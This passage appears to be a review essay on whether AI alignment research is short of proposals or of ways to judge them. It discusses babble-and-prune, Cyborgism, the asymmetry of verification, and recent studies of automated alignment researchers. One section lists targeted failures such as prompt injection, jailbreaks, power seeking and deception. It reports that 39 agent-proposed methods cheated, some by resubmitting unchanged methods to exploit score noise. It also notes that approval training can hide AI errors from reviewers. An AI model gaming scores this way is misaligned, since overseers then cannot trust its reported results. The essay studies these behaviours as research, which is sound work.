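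Only one of the speakers needs to know the method. In his example, Alice tells Bob she has a fix for AI safety. Bob says it sounds interesting, asks her to explain a step he doesn't follow, and says he has some concerns. Before raising them, he asks whether the idea is ready for criticism. Alice may say she would like to write it up first and talk later in the week, or she may welcome the chance to drop the less promising parts.

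Westover noted that researchers in theoretical computer science already move fluidly between designing algorithms and explaining why no algorithm can work. His only change was to separate the two more strictly, for psychological reasons. He said that nobody had yet tested experimentally whether the approach works.

Related experiments give the method mixed support. Mixing ideas and criticism did no visible harm in Nemeth's groups or in Harvey and Kou's, and strict separation may have kept a useful question out of Tyre's babble session. But Bob's request for permission to criticise marks him as an ally, and Curhan's results suggest that this matters a great deal. The request may therefore be the useful part of the method, rather than the separation. A researcher could test this by comparing pairs who follow the two modes, pairs who mix proposals and objections freely, and pairs who mix them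 after the listener has asked whether criticism is welcome.

### Letting a language model generate

The methods described so far ask people to produce the ideas. *Cyborgism*, which Nicholas Kees Dupuis and the pseudonymous researcher janus published on LessWrong in February 2023, gives much of that work to a language model. It proposes that alignment researchers write with models that continue a text but have not been trained as chat assistants. One tool for this, Loom, displays several continuations of a passage as branches of a tree. The researcher picks one, edits it if necessary and asks for more. Dupuis and janus wanted the person to supply the goals and the judgement, so that research could speed up without being handed over to an autonomous AI. The cyborg of the title is a human who thinks with a machine, and the division of labour between them is close to alkjash's division between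 babble and prune.

A model doesn't produce less when its readers will be harsh, so the claim that expected criticism suppresses ideas no longer applies to the generating step. The researcher's judgement and the time it takes to read the candidates then limit the process.

Branching reduces how much the researcher has to read. With four continuations at each of ten points, the researcher reads only 40 passages to reach one of 4^10 possible texts, or about a million. But the researcher has to make each choice before seeing where the branch leads, and may reject a dull opening that would have led to a good argument. Loom keeps abandoned branches, so the researcher can return to one, but needs some reason to suspect that it is worth another look. Projects to build automated alignment researchers also give the model part of the selecting.

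## Whether alignment research lacks proposals or the means to judge them

Language models can now write research proposals by the hundred. That helps alignment research a great deal if the field has too few proposals, and very little if it has plenty and nobody can tell which are good. The complaint that the field rewards finding flaws over making proposals doesn't settle which is the case, because it combines four claims:

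1. Criticism in the field is strict.
2. New proposals are scarce.
3. Proposals are scarce because criticism is strict.
4. More proposals would lead to better results.

The argument for gentler criticism needs all four claims to be true. If proposals are scarce because the problem is hard, gentler criticism won't produce more of them. If people can't pick out the good proposals, extra ones will mostly give them more to read. Even if the claim about strictness is true, the criticism could be accurate, since nearly every proposal so far may fail.

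### Who complains, and about what

Shimi mentioned the field's negativity only in passing. A longer dispute followed an essay in which Wentworth dismissed almost all current alignment research. The essay named a conference as one of the few exceptions. A researcher who had helped organise it replied that blanket dismissals were silly, and named several lines of work he valued, such as having AI systems debate in front of a judge. He thought a habit of dismissing mainstream ideas was hardening in parts of the rationalist community, and feared it would make others less willing to listen to theorists.

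This supports the claim that criticism is strict, at least from one camp towards another. But it doesn't show that strictness makes proposals scarce, because participants in the dispute said the kind of work Wentworth dismissed was increasingly dominant. Severe criticism probably deters only people who care about the critic's opinion.

Another researcher accepted that the criticism was severe but rejected the complaint. This researcher had told tens or hundreds of newcomers about obstacles that the researcher considered fatal, and nearly all of the newcomers went on to do work that ignored those obstacles. The researcher argued that the field could progress only by understanding the obstacles, and that somebody has to state them first.

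Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who posts as TurnTrout, considers parts of the field too lenient. He thinks words such as "deconfusion" shield much alignment theorising from refutation, and that many of the field's standard ideas make no testable predictions until AI is already advancing out of control. He also recalled convincing people that a claim was true and that an unpopular conclusion followed from it, yet they still rejected the conclusion. If he is right, the filter is inaccurate, and making it more lenient or stricter will not solve the problem without changing what it responds to.

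In 2020, Richard Ngo thought LessWrong accepted ideas too easily. In 2026, he wrote that the most productive intellectual environments are "very encouraging of unusual and out-of-the-box thinking", and gave early LessWrong as an example. He said that Resolution, an alignment research organisation, had just withdrawn its job offer to him because his public political statements might make it harder to hire other people. In the discussion that followed, he said that advice to be more careful can act as a "general-purpose suppressant of novel thinking". He recalled that machine-learning researchers could always find some carelessness in LessWrong's old arguments about advanced AI, which gave them a reason to dismiss those arguments.

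Ngo's two positions are compatible, since a reader can welcome a strange idea without believing it. But the case that prompted his remark concerned political opinions, not a research proposal, so it is weak evidence that the field suppresses proposals. Ngo also reported that the organisation had a worry similar to his own. It feared that academics new to alignment would stay away because of him, though he didn't get the impression that any particular person had said so.

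### What a count of entries can establish

Contests are a fairly direct test of whether proposals are scarce. When ARC offered money for ways of eliciting latent knowledge, it received 197 proposals and gave awards to 56. So the field can produce many proposals on a difficult topic when someone asks, pays and promises to read them.

The suppression claim, however, is about proposals that people would have made and didn't. The organisers of a prize would receive 200 entries whether 200 people had an idea or 2,000 did and nine in ten kept quiet. The share of entries that win is no better a guide, because it depends on the budget and the judges' standards. A funder that supports one application in ten may have turned away nine bad ideas or several good ones. A rise in entries from one year to the next could come from a larger field, bigger awards or wider advertising.

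A contest also removes some of what supposedly keeps people quiet, since entrants write for a judge who has agreed to read their work. A large number of entries doesn't rule out suppression, because people may be submitting ideas they hadn't dared to post.

To measure suppression, someone has to find out about the proposals that never appeared, as Nemeth and her colleagues tried to do by asking their groups for unspoken ideas. A survey could ask alignment researchers how many ideas they drafted in the past year, how many they showed to anyone, and why they dropped the rest. The reasons matter most, since an author who drops an idea after finding the flaw has saved everyone time. A funder could also run an experiment, inviting a random half of a list of researchers to submit proposals under their own names for open comment and the other half to submit anonymously to a single reader. If the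 anonymous half sent in many more proposals and judges rated them as highly as the named ones, that would be good evidence for the suppression claim.

### Many research groups, few new agendas

The complaint may be more about research agendas, meaning whole approaches to the problem, than about single proposals. In a discussion from about 2022 on whether to expand the field to 10,000 people, one participant pointed to rapid growth in the number of new alignment groups. Another agreed about the groups but found almost no new agendas among them, and said that nearly all the agendas on a recent list were at least five years old, though some had changed form.

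Most of the causes the two participants suggested don't involve harsh criticism. The first people in the field had to invent their own agendas, but newcomers can join an existing one, which is much easier when the problem is hard. Newcomers also hear that they need close mentoring, and mentors usually teach their own approach. Norms of intellectual humility may encourage people to defer to senior researchers. The field's growth may also produce conformity, because large groups punish harmful deviations more readily than they reward useful ones.

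A researcher who comes to think alignment is harder than they had believed could also find fewer agendas promising, even if people propose new ones at the same rate. Their complaint about a lack of promising agendas would then reflect their stricter standards.

Lack of funding is another possible cause. A member of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague wrote in 2026 that the group had struggled to retain people and raise funds between 2023 and 2025. He thought the group would have grown if it had worked on drawing out the unused abilities of language models, which it had avoided because the work could speed up AI development. Its funding has since improved. If he is right, more funding could produce more of this research even if people criticised it as they do now.

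Refine is a weak test of the mentoring explanation. None of its five participants produced a radically new agenda, so freedom from an established mentor was not enough in that case.

Another explanation is that researchers can't assess alignment work well, so newcomers may aim for work that high-status people recognise as good, and those people may have gained their status the same way. One proposed remedy was a competition in which judges compare two anonymous proposals point by point. The comparison would probably make judging more accurate, since Landesberg's AI judge did much better when given two answers side by side. Anonymity would also protect authors who fear for their reputations.

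### Whether checking is easier than producing

Babble and prune works well only if people are much better at verifying ideas than at producing them, as alkjash assumed when he compared thinking to a randomised algorithm.

For many tasks, checking an answer is easier than producing one. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Sudoku, where a puzzle takes a long time to solve but a finished grid is trivial to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but someone can quickly check that it works. Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that evaluation is easier than generation. He admits that people are bad at finding all the bugs in a large program, but if a second language model points to possible bugs, a person can check each one much more easily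 than they could have found it. In effect, the model babbles criticisms and the person prunes them.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, argued that people who rely on this principle overrate how well buyers can judge what they buy. He wrote that if he researched his keyboard, refrigerator, carpet or flip-flops in depth, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. But buyers don't know which features to look at, so the flaw doesn't affect sales and the manufacturer has no reason to remove it. He expects alignment research delegated to AI to be bad for the same reason.

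In the comments, he described a case where even hindsight doesn't help. Suppose a company's product works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If the product fails, a worker who built one small component can't tell whether that component was at fault. He also described hiring a contractor to write code. The buyer can see that the program runs, but checking that it has no security holes, or that it does what the buyer really wants, may take as much work as writing it. This directly answers the Instagram example, in which the quick check covers only whether the site works.

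Commenters raised several objections:

- A buyer with an hour to spend isn't looking for a product that nobody could improve. They want one that is better than going without, and they usually get it.
- Wentworth was comparing the wrong things. The question is whether people can evaluate a piece of work with less effort than it would take them to produce something equally good.
- One commenter who had researched popular products mostly discovered good features that weren't obvious at first.

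Wentworth said that his view was testable, but that a test would take a lot of work because someone would have to research many different things in depth.

Checking something can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. A judge can still reject any program that is too strange to follow and ask for another, much as a code reviewer sends back code that is hard to read. This protects the judge from accepting something bad, but it also leads to more good proposals being rejected, especially unfamiliar ones. A field that wants unusual ideas therefore can't rely on this approach as heavily as a software company can.

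One commenter divided hard cases into those where the reviewer knows they are unsure, and can ask for an explanation, and those where the reviewer is confident and wrong. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely be confident and wrong. Wentworth's examples of household goods are all cases of this kind, so he and the commenter disagree mostly about how common such cases are.

Another commenter suggested that Wentworth and Christiano could learn more from alignment itself than from air conditioners, since both have watched alignment researchers argue for years without agreeing. In the commenter's view, the two differ mostly about whether much more capable AI debaters would settle such arguments. Someone else objected that Christiano doesn't think checking is easy in general and finds it hard, for instance, to tell whether a job candidate is good.

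Checking that a proposal fails is also different from checking that it works. In ARC's game, one counterexample defeats a training method, and a reader can follow it in minutes, but nobody can show that quickly that a method works in every case. If readers give credit for what they can verify, they will give more of it to people who find flaws, even if nobody is hostile to proposals. This imbalance could explain the complaint's picture of the field, and asking critics to be kinder would not change it.

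### Which alignment work people can judge

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge "number-go-up" work by whether a measurement improved. They judge what he calls normal science by whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and whether the mathematics is right. They can judge conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, only by thinking and arguing, because they have no experiment or proof to rely on.

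Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly strong record of judging normal science and a much weaker one of judging conceptual research. He counts a lot of alignment work as normal science, including an experiment which found that training language models to write insecure code made them misaligned in other ways. But he counts the report on eliciting latent knowledge as conceptual, so its builder and breaker were working in the area where he trusts human judgement least. A single clear counterexample is still easier to judge than most conceptual claims.

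He also distinguishes judging work from judging the process that produced it. A detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Readers of human research also rely on knowing that the author was trying to get it right, and they may not know this about an AI. So readers who can judge proposals from colleagues may be worse at judging equally good proposals from a machine.

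Carlsmith is nonetheless fairly optimistic, because researchers can improve methods of judging through experiments. For instance, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether those people catch the mistakes with an AI's help. This would also measure how accurate the field's critics are, which the complaint leaves out. He admits that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it is unclear whose standard an AI should meet.

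Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, are more worried. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) defines a class of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. One example is deciding which research directions are worth pursuing, the judgement that more proposals would most require. Physicists believed for decades in the ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and a better theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because it could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system.

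Another of their examples is combining evidence. Suppose five tests each miss a dangerous flaw one time in five. If the errors are independent, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. But if all five miss the flaw whenever a shared assumption is false, and that assumption is false one time in ten, they will all miss it at least one time in ten. Research by copies of the same model probably shares more assumptions than research by different people, so Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse. They also expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI's errors where human reviewers are least likely to notice them, because it removes the errors that reviewers do notice.

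If they are right, producing more proposals may not improve results in conceptual alignment research, even if it would in the rest of the field.

### A machine that proposes and a benchmark that judges

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested machine-generated proposals on problems where solutions are easy to judge. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten specific failures out of small language models.

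| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving up a true answer because the user believes otherwise |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request that the user has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating something the model knows is false when under pressure |
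| Hallucination | Making claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape what the model writes |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when the model doesn't know |

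For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, and saw the score before proposing again.

The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five public tests. A method that raised a model from 0.60 to 0.80 on a test with a maximum of 1 had closed half the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, while one that closed 40 per cent on all three scored 0.4. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues checked that the gains were real on a further test that the agents never saw, and the top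 method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures.

They compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The participants supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Running a team of five agents for that long costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, not counting the computing for training. One person's time costs up to $1,200, for eight hours at $150 an hour.

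The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per failure. Even if people and agents had equally good ideas on average and the scoring were perfect, the best of 150 would be expected to beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

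These results support the claim that generating more proposals helps, provided there is a quick and fairly accurate way to score them. They give less support to the call for stranger proposals, because the range of methods stayed flat or narrowed slightly as scores rose. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own corrected answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. The agents improved mostly by revising what worked, which is closer to Gabora's account of honing an idea than to alkjash's babble. Giving them a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

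In two extra runs, the agents could use only methods that an AI judge considered novel enough. Their winning methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the main score. In separate simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. So novelty sometimes helped, and the researchers could tell when because they had a second measure.

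Of 1,601 proposed methods, 39 involved cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score from random variation. None was among the methods Chen and colleagues reported, though one reached the top three for its failure.

Chen and colleagues chose these failures because public tests exist for them, and gave eliciting latent knowledge as an example of a harder problem to supervise. Their results therefore don't show that more proposals would help with the conceptual work that builder and breaker was designed for. They also don't show whether criticism suppresses human proposals, since the 28 people received no criticism before submitting.

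### Papers that their experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions without a score. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions were about controlling the personas that language models adopt and detecting when the data given to a model for tables have changed in character. Each agent had six days and $3,000 to spend on running the model, plus a budget for experiments. One of the original authors then reviewed each agent's paper as if for the conference.

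The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no human help. But the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Repeating one question with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced much the same result.

The agents' main problem was how they tested their ideas. Both reviewers noted that the initial ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped their more ambitious hypotheses after small tests on hand-made or artificial data, which were too weak to show whether the hypotheses were true. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents were adequate at babble but wrongly rejected ideas at the first filter, where no later stage could correct the mistake.

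They also received plenty of criticism and used it badly. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the fatal faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as equally important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Demski's rule that a breaker should look first for the broadest objection would address this problem.

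The AI reviewer was strict, but Kirgis and colleagues could not establish whether it was accurate, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. One of the outside AI reviewing tools had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Measuring accuracy would require giving the same reviewers both good and bad papers.

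The experiment is evidence against the idea that generating more proposals is enough, at least for open-ended questions. The study was small, with only two questions, and its reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues preferred such reviewers because ordinary peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each committee accepted 250 of 1,000 papers and they disagreed about 250, both would accept only 125, so each would reject half of the papers the other accepted.

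About half of the variation in the review scores was subjective. If the other half reflects real quality, one committee's scores correlate with quality at about 0.71, and the average of two committees' scores at about 0.82. By the best-of-n formula, having a second committee judge the same 100 papers would improve the expected quality of the best-scoring paper about as much as giving the first committee 200 more papers to read.
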